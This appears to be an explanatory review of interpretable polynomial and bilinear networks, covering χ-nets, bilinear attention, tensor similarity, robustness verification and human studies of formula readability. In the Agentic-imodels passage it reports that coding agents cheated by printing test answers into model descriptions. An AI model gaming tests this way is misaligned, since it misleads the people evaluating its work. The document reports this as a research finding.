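Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) call their stack of bilinear layers a χ-net in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. A table of weights first turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, the bilinear layers process that list, and another table turns the result into scores. Each layer also receives a constant 1, which adds the lower-degree terms to the polynomial.

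Their algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), ranks the internal directions by their effect on the whole network. A small example shows why this takes some care:

a = 100x²

b = y²

output = 0.0001a² + 5b²

Going by the first layer alone, a looks a hundred times as important as b. Going by the last line alone, a looks negligible. Multiplied out, the output is x⁴ + 5y⁴, so b matters more, but only by a factor of five. ODT finds this without multiplying out:

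1. *Orthogonalise.* Starting from the input, the algorithm rewrites each layer so that its outputs have the same size and do not overlap, and passes the correction on to the next layer. Here a becomes x², and its weight in the output becomes 0.0001 × 100² = 1.
2. *Diagonalise.* Working back from the output, it calculates how much of the network's total size (in this example, the sum of the squared coefficients) passes through each direction. If several units share a job, it finds the combinations that separate it. Here x² has a share of 1/26 and y² has 25/26.
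3. *Truncate.* It removes the directions with the smallest shares.

Dooms and colleagues prove that if every cut is small enough, the network's overall size changes by at most a chosen fraction. Deeper networks need smaller cuts, because a direction in an early layer appears many times in the written-out network. To keep the total change below 10%, each cut may lose about 0.07% with three layers but only 0.0005% with ten.

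The guarantee covers the coefficients but not the predictions. Removing the x² term from the example changes the coefficients by about 20%, but at x = 2 and y = 1 the output falls from 21 to 5. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on prediction errors to future work, so they tested truncation on images.

The experiment used photographs of house numbers and a three-layer network with 256 internal dimensions. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. The next table shows roughly how many directions carry most of the weight at each point in the network, first from analysing each layer by itself and then from ODT.

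| Place in the network | Each layer by itself | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first bilinear layer | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After the first | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After the second | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After the third | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The constant counts as one direction, so a value below 2 would mean that the network is linear at that point. The first two layers are close to linear, because about 90% of their weight is in products with the constant, which are just weighted sums.

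Dooms and colleagues could then read the network by calculating eigenvectors for each digit in the last layer, as Pearce and colleagues had done for a single layer, and tracing them back through the nearly linear layers to the pixels. The resulting pictures look like typical digits and help to explain individual decisions. For a 3 that looked rather like a 9, the strongest single contribution favoured 9, but many small negative ones cancelled it, and 3 scored slightly higher.

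ODT succeeded in revealing a simplicity that layer-by-layer analysis had missed, but that simplicity also means the network made little use of its depth. Although it could have used terms of degree eight, it mostly behaved like one bilinear layer acting on preprocessed inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence that people can read a network that uses its full depth. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with more complex interactions to be harder to interpret.

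The algorithm also scales poorly with network width. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the width and its memory use with the third. One table that grows with the cube of the width takes about 67 megabytes at a width of 256 and 275 gigabytes at 4,096.

### Accuracy on images

Dooms and colleagues compared χ-nets with ReLU networks on the house numbers:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
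|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23%, so multiplication provides nearly all the benefit of activation functions. The remaining gap is about two percentage points, so a four-layer χ-net makes about an eighth more errors. The gap may be larger when data are scarce. ReLU networks kept improving with more passes over the same images, but χ-nets sometimes did not.

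For larger image tasks, Dooms and colleagues point to Multilinear Operator Networks (MONet), an image-recognition design without activation functions that Cheng, Chrysos and others published in 2024. They cite it as evidence that such networks can stay competitive as models and datasets grow.

### Attention without softmax

Most language models are transformers. They divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and use a mechanism called attention to move information between them. Each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

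Softmax uses exponentials and division, so it is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention calculates two scores for each pair of tokens instead, using separate tables of weights, and multiplies them. Suppose a token can draw on three earlier ones:

| Earlier token | First score | Second score | Bilinear weight | Softmax of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.705 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.259 |
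| C | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.035 |

Bilinear weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one. Token C gets a fairly large weight because both of its scores are negative, which would not happen with softmax.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe bilinear attention as a polynomial of degree five, because every term in its output contains two queries, two keys and a value. A tensor transformer combines bilinear attention with bilinear layers. Bilinear attention followed by a bilinear layer has degree ten, and each further pair multiplies the degree by ten. A tensor transformer as deep as GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would have twelve such pairs and degree one trillion.

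Bilinear attention can save computation on long texts. The product of two scores equals a single score between two longer lists made of all the products of entries from the original lists. The model can therefore keep a running total over the earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair of tokens. If queries have 128 entries, this takes fewer operations once the text is longer than 128², or 16,384, tokens. But the model can produce a smaller variety of attention patterns on such texts.

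### The cost in training

Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear layers but ordinary attention needed about 6% more training data. A later comparison used four language models with about 500 million parameters, trained on web text until they reached the same error. The standard model used softmax attention and SwiGLU layers, which are bilinear layers with an activation function on one side. Removing that activation function made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more batches of training data.

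The 4% figure is only a rough measure of bilinear attention's disadvantage. Softmax attention ran faster because optimised code for it already existed, and the count of batches doesn't include this difference. Bilinear attention also has two sets of queries and keys, which gave the model about 10% more parameters. In smaller models, the bilinear versions did much worse, perhaps because the training settings suited softmax models of that size. The researcher who trained the models estimated that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

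These models were not entirely polynomial. They rescaled each query and key by its own length, which, like instance normalisation, is not a polynomial operation. They also rescaled the values between layers. Rescaling the input to a single bilinear layer without biases changes only the size of the output, since doubling the input quadruples every output. In a full model, the layer's output is added to its input, so their relative sizes matter. An exact analysis of the weights therefore covers most, but not all, of such a model.

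### Comparing two networks without data

In the house-number experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the symmetric parts of the weights to detect a flaw they had planted. Their measure, tensor similarity, compares the outputs of two polynomial networks on the same random inputs from a normal distribution. Roughly, it multiplies the two networks' outputs, averages the products, and divides by the typical size of each network's outputs, which gives a number between −1 and 1. For polynomials, one can calculate this average from the weights, without any inputs.

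For single-layer networks, the similarity is 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. A similarity of exactly 1 therefore guarantees a match up to scale on every possible input, which no finite test set could do. A similarity just below 1 does not. For x drawn from a standard normal distribution, the growth law 1.5x and the version with a small spurious term, 1.5x + 0.0015x², have a similarity of 0.9999985, but at x = 1000 the second is twice the first.

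The guarantee is also weaker for deep networks. Taking the full symmetric part of a deep network would require expanding it, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. To see what this misses, consider two networks with two layers each:

- One computes xy in its first layer and squares it in its second.
- The other computes x² and y² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second.

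Both networks compute x²y², but the layer-by-layer procedure in the paper's appendix gives them a similarity of zero. So for deep networks, a similarity of 1 still proves that two functions are the same up to scale, but a low similarity does not prove that they differ.

Most of the tests used a single bilinear layer. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 from house numbers and added the other digits one at a time. They then left out the 9s, so that the network forgot them, and finally put them back. They compared only the weights that determine the score for 9. After the network had forgotten the 9s, these weights resembled those from before it was trained on any 9s and had almost nothing in common with those from the stages that included them. Comparing raw weights or outputs showed this much less clearly.

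They then took a second network, trained from different random weights, and calculated how its function changed when it learned the 9s. The similarity between this change and the first network rose when the first network learned the 9s, dropped when it forgot them and recovered when it relearned them. The two networks evidently learned similar things about 9s.

In another test, a network learned addition modulo 113. It quickly memorised the training examples, and much later its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity showed that the function kept changing long after accuracy had stopped improving, and settled only near the end of training.

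The only deep model Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested was a small language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no bilinear layers and 2.9 million parameters. They compared 101 versions saved during training. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest versions from the rest. They acknowledge that their experiments do more to show how to detect changes than how to find the components responsible. We know that the language model changed at each transition, but not what it learned.

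### Proving that a prediction will not change

Someone who relies on a classifier may want to know how wrong the input can be before the answer changes. Suppose a network classifies whether prey are increasing, and it has learned the correct rate, 1.5x − xy, for x prey and y predators. With two prey and one predator the answer is yes, and it can change only where the rate is zero, which happens with no prey or with 1.5 predators. The nearest such point to (2, 1) is (2, 1.5), which is 0.5 away. The answer therefore cannot change as long as the combined error in the two counts is less than 0.5.

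*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) extends this calculation to networks that raise weighted sums to a power. The nearest point on the boundary must satisfy a set of polynomial equations. The method starts from simpler equations with known solutions, gradually changes them into the required ones and follows each solution as they change. This finds every candidate, including those with complex coordinates, and the distance to the nearest real one is the safe distance.

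The cost depends on the number of candidates, and Alexandr and colleagues derive formulas for it. A network with one hidden layer of squares typically has twice as many candidates as it has inputs or hidden units, whichever is smaller. With cubes, the number roughly doubles with each additional input, provided there are enough hidden units. Depth also increases the number quickly. For a network with eight inputs that squares its weighted sums in each hidden layer, and whose layers have at least eight units, the formulas give:

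| Hidden layers | Degree | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 13,120 |
| 3 | 8 | 7,686,400 |

Some network structures make the problem easier by reducing the number of candidates. In a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of squares, narrowing the second layer to two units reduces the number from 52 to 36. In experiments by Alexandr and colleagues, a simplified attention layer of degree three, with ten input numbers and no softmax, had at most 1,155 candidates, compared with 3,069 for a typical polynomial of that degree. They also added a training penalty that favours boundaries with fewer candidates, which cut the number from four to two on a toy problem.

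They tested the method on networks with eight inputs and either 6 or 10 hidden units. Of the 160 test cases, half had a planted counterexample, a nearby input that the network had learned to classify differently. The method did not wrongly certify any of these. Each case took less than a tenth of a second with squares and about five seconds with cubes.

Researchers can verify ReLU networks exactly too, although this may also take exponential time, and faster methods give looser guarantees. For polynomial networks, the formulas let researchers predict how hard a given design will be to verify. Large networks are still hard to verify, and Alexandr and colleagues call scaling up a central challenge.

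### Polynomial features in ordinary models

Most language models in use are not polynomials, but researchers can still look for quadratic patterns in the values they compute. To do this, Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders in 2026 on a version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. A bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of values, and each of its features is a sum of squares with positive or negative weights. This lets a feature represent a curved region, such as an ellipsoid, and not only a direction.

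Some of these features have a recognisable meaning. One is active on years, and another is positive for the phrases "for instance" and "for example" and negative for "for" in other contexts. But the features cannot distinguish a list of values from the same list with every sign flipped, because all the products stay the same.

Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of feature. Those made from a single square gave the least accurate reconstruction, those combining a few squares did better, and unrestricted quadratics were the most accurate. But most of the unrestricted features involved nearly all the available directions, so nobody could visualise them. When features were restricted to a few squares, five directions described most of them well. The formulas were short because training required it, and this reduced accuracy somewhat.

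A bilinear autoencoder is a post hoc method. Its formulas are exact for the autoencoder, but Qwen does not compute with them. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to change a feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Without that test, it is unclear whether the model uses the patterns that the features show in its values.

### Proof is ahead of understanding

One can prove a property of a network without understanding the network. The safe distance of 0.5 in the predator-prey example follows from algebra, and the proof requires no knowledge of predators or prey. Similarly, anyone can check that two single-layer networks compute the same function without knowing what the function does. Conversely, a person can recognise the pictures of digits, but no theorem bounds the errors of a reader who uses a few of those pictures to predict the network's answers.

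Researchers have trained tensor transformers with 500 million parameters. But in 2026, a researcher who builds them to make language models readable wrote that interpreting one the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) was not yet possible. Even a single language task and some toy problems were still very difficult, despite the algebraic tools.

The number of terms is one reason. In a stack of twelve bilinear layers without attention, a term of the highest degree multiplies 4,096 inputs. ODT can discard directions that hardly affect the output, but the result is short enough to read only if the network has learned something simple, as it had for the house numbers. Predicting text requires information about grammar, names and facts, so there is less reason to expect a short description of a language model.

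Few people have worked on the problem. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) survey uses of tensors throughout the development of language models and find only a handful of very recent works that use this multiplicative structure to interpret a model. The lack of success so far may partly reflect how little researchers have tried.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that polynomial models would be useful test beds even if they never performed as well as standard models. The argument is plausible for the layers between attention steps, since many current models use SwiGLU layers, which are nearly bilinear. It is less clear for attention, because softmax tends to concentrate on a few tokens while bilinear attention spreads its weights more widely. A failure to understand a polynomial language model would also be informative. Since researchers can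 analyse its layers exactly, the failure would show that activation functions are not the only thing that makes ordinary models hard to understand.

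## How well people can use a formula they can read

Most researchers who recover equations from data equate interpretability with having few terms, according to *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025). But experiments on readers suggest that a short formula helps with some tasks and can hinder others.

### Pricing apartments with a formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model, which is a polynomial of degree one. The simplest version was

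price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants got this model and others got one with eight inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, about half saw the coefficients and the rest saw only the model's predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

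In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the predictions. Those who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, behind people who saw no formula. An eight-input formula is short for a recovered equation, since even an unpruned cubic in two inputs has ten terms.

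Being able to predict the model's output did not lead people to follow it more closely. Participants with the two-input formula strayed from its predictions about as much as those with the eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, however, they would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high because every bathroom adds $350,000 however few bedrooms there are. People who could see that coefficient stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not, although seeing it might be expected to help them catch the mistake. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

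Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients did no harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them, people with the formula again did about as well as people without it.

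The formula did help the researchers find the flaw. They designed the odd apartments after noticing the large bathroom coefficient, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. A modeller examining a recovered equation is doing something closer to the researchers' task than to the participants', so the experiments may understate how useful a formula is to a modeller. The experiments also involved only laypeople and linear models.

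### What makes a formula hard

For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas and collected 2,672 answers from 334 people. In one question, people had to estimate the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The answer is about −41. Other questions were about how a formula behaves, such as whether it has a value everywhere in some interval.

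They multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted a formula to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Symbols include variables, constants and operations. Sines and cosines are non-arithmetic operations, and a nesting is one such operation applied to another. The survey did not include tanh, but if we count it like a sine and write powers as repeated multiplication, we can score some formulas with two inputs:

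| Formula | Symbols | Operations | Tanh functions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey equation, 1.5x − xy | 7 | 3 | 0 | 76.2 |
| Full polynomial of degree two | 27 | 13 | 0 | 67.2 |
| Tanh network with two hidden units | 27 | 14 | 2 | 59.9 |
| Full polynomial of degree three | 59 | 29 | 0 | 52.8 |

At equal length, the polynomial is about seven points easier than the tanh network. Each tanh lowers the score by 4.1 points in total, as much as four or five extra multiplications. But the full cubic scores lower than the small tanh network, so an unpruned polynomial can lose its advantage.

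These scores are rough. The fitted formula explains only about half of the variation in 73 data points, and the survey's formulas were much shorter than the cubic. Many respondents came from universities or an online mathematics forum, so they were probably more comfortable with algebra than most people. The questions also tested calculation and behaviour, which are easier to mark than understanding of what a coefficient means.

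### Language models as readers

More recent studies often use language models as readers. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the printed description of a fitted model and asked questions about it, such as what the model predicts for certain inputs or which input would produce a given output. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tests for ordinary linear regression and 17% for TabPFN, an accurate black-box model. They say it is unclear how well these scores reflect what people can read.

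The researchers then had coding agents design new models to be accurate and pass the tests. Some agents cheated by printing the answers to test questions in the model's description. A less obvious problem is that HingeEBM, a design with one version that passed 71% of the tests, prints a simplified linear equation but uses a more complicated function to make its predictions. The printed equation is in effect a post hoc explanation, even though it comes with the model.

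*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) used three language models to rate whether a reader with some knowledge of the field could restate a formula in one sentence, but cautions that the models do not replace expert biochemists. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in such tests can bypass the explanations. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people answered 83.2% of warm-up questions correctly, but they read plots, not formulas.

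No study appears to have compared how well readers do with a polynomial network and a tanh network trained on the same data. The claim that polynomial networks are easier to read therefore rests on indirect evidence, such as the effects of formula length and non-arithmetic operations in the survey.

### Coefficients need meaningful variables

A coefficient is meaningful only if its variable stands for something. In HIRES, the model of eight plant chemicals, the coefficient −1.71 is the rate at which the first chemical reacts away. It has units, and a chemist could measure it in a separate experiment.

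When a formula's inputs are pixels, moving every digit in a set of images one pixel to the right moves each coefficient to a different pixel, although the digits themselves haven't changed. Rudin, who usually favours sparse models, writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". As an alternative, she describes networks that compare parts of an image, such as a bird's head or throat, with parts of training images and base their prediction on the similarities.

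The coefficients of a direction inside a language model are informative only after someone works out what the direction represents. Replacing tanh with multiplication changes how a network combines its inputs, but doesn't show what those inputs represent.

People can misread a formula even when its variables are meaningful. The $350,000 in the apartment formula is not what an owner would gain by adding a bathroom, because apartments with more bathrooms tend to differ in other ways. The eight-input model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, although few buyers would pay less for an extra room. That total overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, so the coefficients compensate for each other.

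### Different formulas for the same data

Suppose that y is always exactly 2x in the data and the output is always 3x. Then 1.5y fits perfectly too, and so does any formula ax + by with a + 2b = 3. The formulas disagree once y changes by itself:

| Formula | x = 1, y = 2 | x = 1, y = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5y | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5x − y | 3 | 2 |

Raising y has no effect in one of these formulas, increases the output in another and decreases it in the third. All three are easy to read, but we cannot determine from the data which is right.

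Scholl and colleagues prove that data determine a linear law uniquely if and only if no candidate term is a weighted sum of the others. This condition can fail without any coincidence in the data. For example, if prey without predators grow at the rate dx/dt = 1.5x, the rate at which their growth speeds up is both 1.5 times the growth rate and 2.25 times the population, so two different formulas fit the same data. Sparse laws, which are the easiest to read, may be particularly prone to such ambiguity. Morina and colleagues cite a recent result that sparse linear systems, unlike dense ones, have a nonzero probability of being impossible to identify.

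In real data, y would only be close to 2x, so enough measurements could separate the formulas. Suppose y typically differs from 2x by 0.1 and the errors in the output have a standard deviation of 3. The difference between 3x and 1.5y would reach two standard errors after about 1,600 measurements. If an experimenter could make y differ from 2x by 1 instead, about 16 measurements would be enough.

Noise also produces competing formulas, even when the inputs are not correlated. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) explains that above a certain noise level, no algorithm can identify the true formula from the data alone. Well below that level, all the formulas that fit nearly as well as the best one resemble the true one, but near it, very different formulas can fit about equally well. Researchers call a set of models that fit nearly as well as the best one a Rashomon set, after the film in which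 witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Allowing only polynomials rules out many rival formulas by assumption. Scholl and colleagues prove that if the law could be any continuous function, the data would determine it only if there were data points arbitrarily close to every possible combination of input values. A polynomial network can give a unique answer with far less data because its user has already excluded all other functions, including xy/(1 + x), which describes predation when each predator can eat only a limited amount.

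Rudin uses Rashomon sets to argue for interpretable models. If many different models fit the data well, at least one is probably simple enough to read. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the large number of good models to noise and adds that there may be fewer in problems without noise. So when many models fit well, a readable, accurate formula is easier to find, but it is harder to know whether that formula is the true mechanism.

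### Checking and correcting a formula

Rudin's main concern is high-stakes decisions, where people need to know what the model does so that they can object when it is wrong. Her argument holds even if the formula is not the true mechanism. COMPAS, which scores the risk of reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about three quarters of the forms contain at least one error. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate, and a defendant could check them by hand. COMPAS also seems to ignore the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges do not know this. They could see the omission if the model were public and readable.

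People can correct a mistake in an exact formula and know what else the correction will change. The owner of the apartment model could subtract an amount for each bathroom beyond the number of bedrooms, and predictions for all other apartments would stay the same. If the $350,000 per bathroom came from a formula fitted to a tanh network, the owner would first have to check whether the network's predictions also rose by that amount per bathroom. Correcting the fitted formula would not change the network, so there would be two models to troubleshoot instead of one, as Rudin puts it.

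Writing out rival formulas also helps people choose between them. The values of 1.5y and 3x differ most where y is farthest from 2x, so that is where to measure next. Formulas fitted to a tanh network could suggest the same experiment, but if one of them failed there, the network itself could still be right.

Rudin also reports a practical benefit from her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the researchers correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. This is one researcher's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

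An exact formula makes such checks possible, but the apartment experiments show that people may not make them while working through individual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual inputs. For a polynomial, software could flag some of these inputs using only the formula and the range of the training data. It could warn the user whenever a term that was always small in training becomes one of the largest. The spurious x³ term in the degree-three predator-prey formula does this when there are 100 prey.
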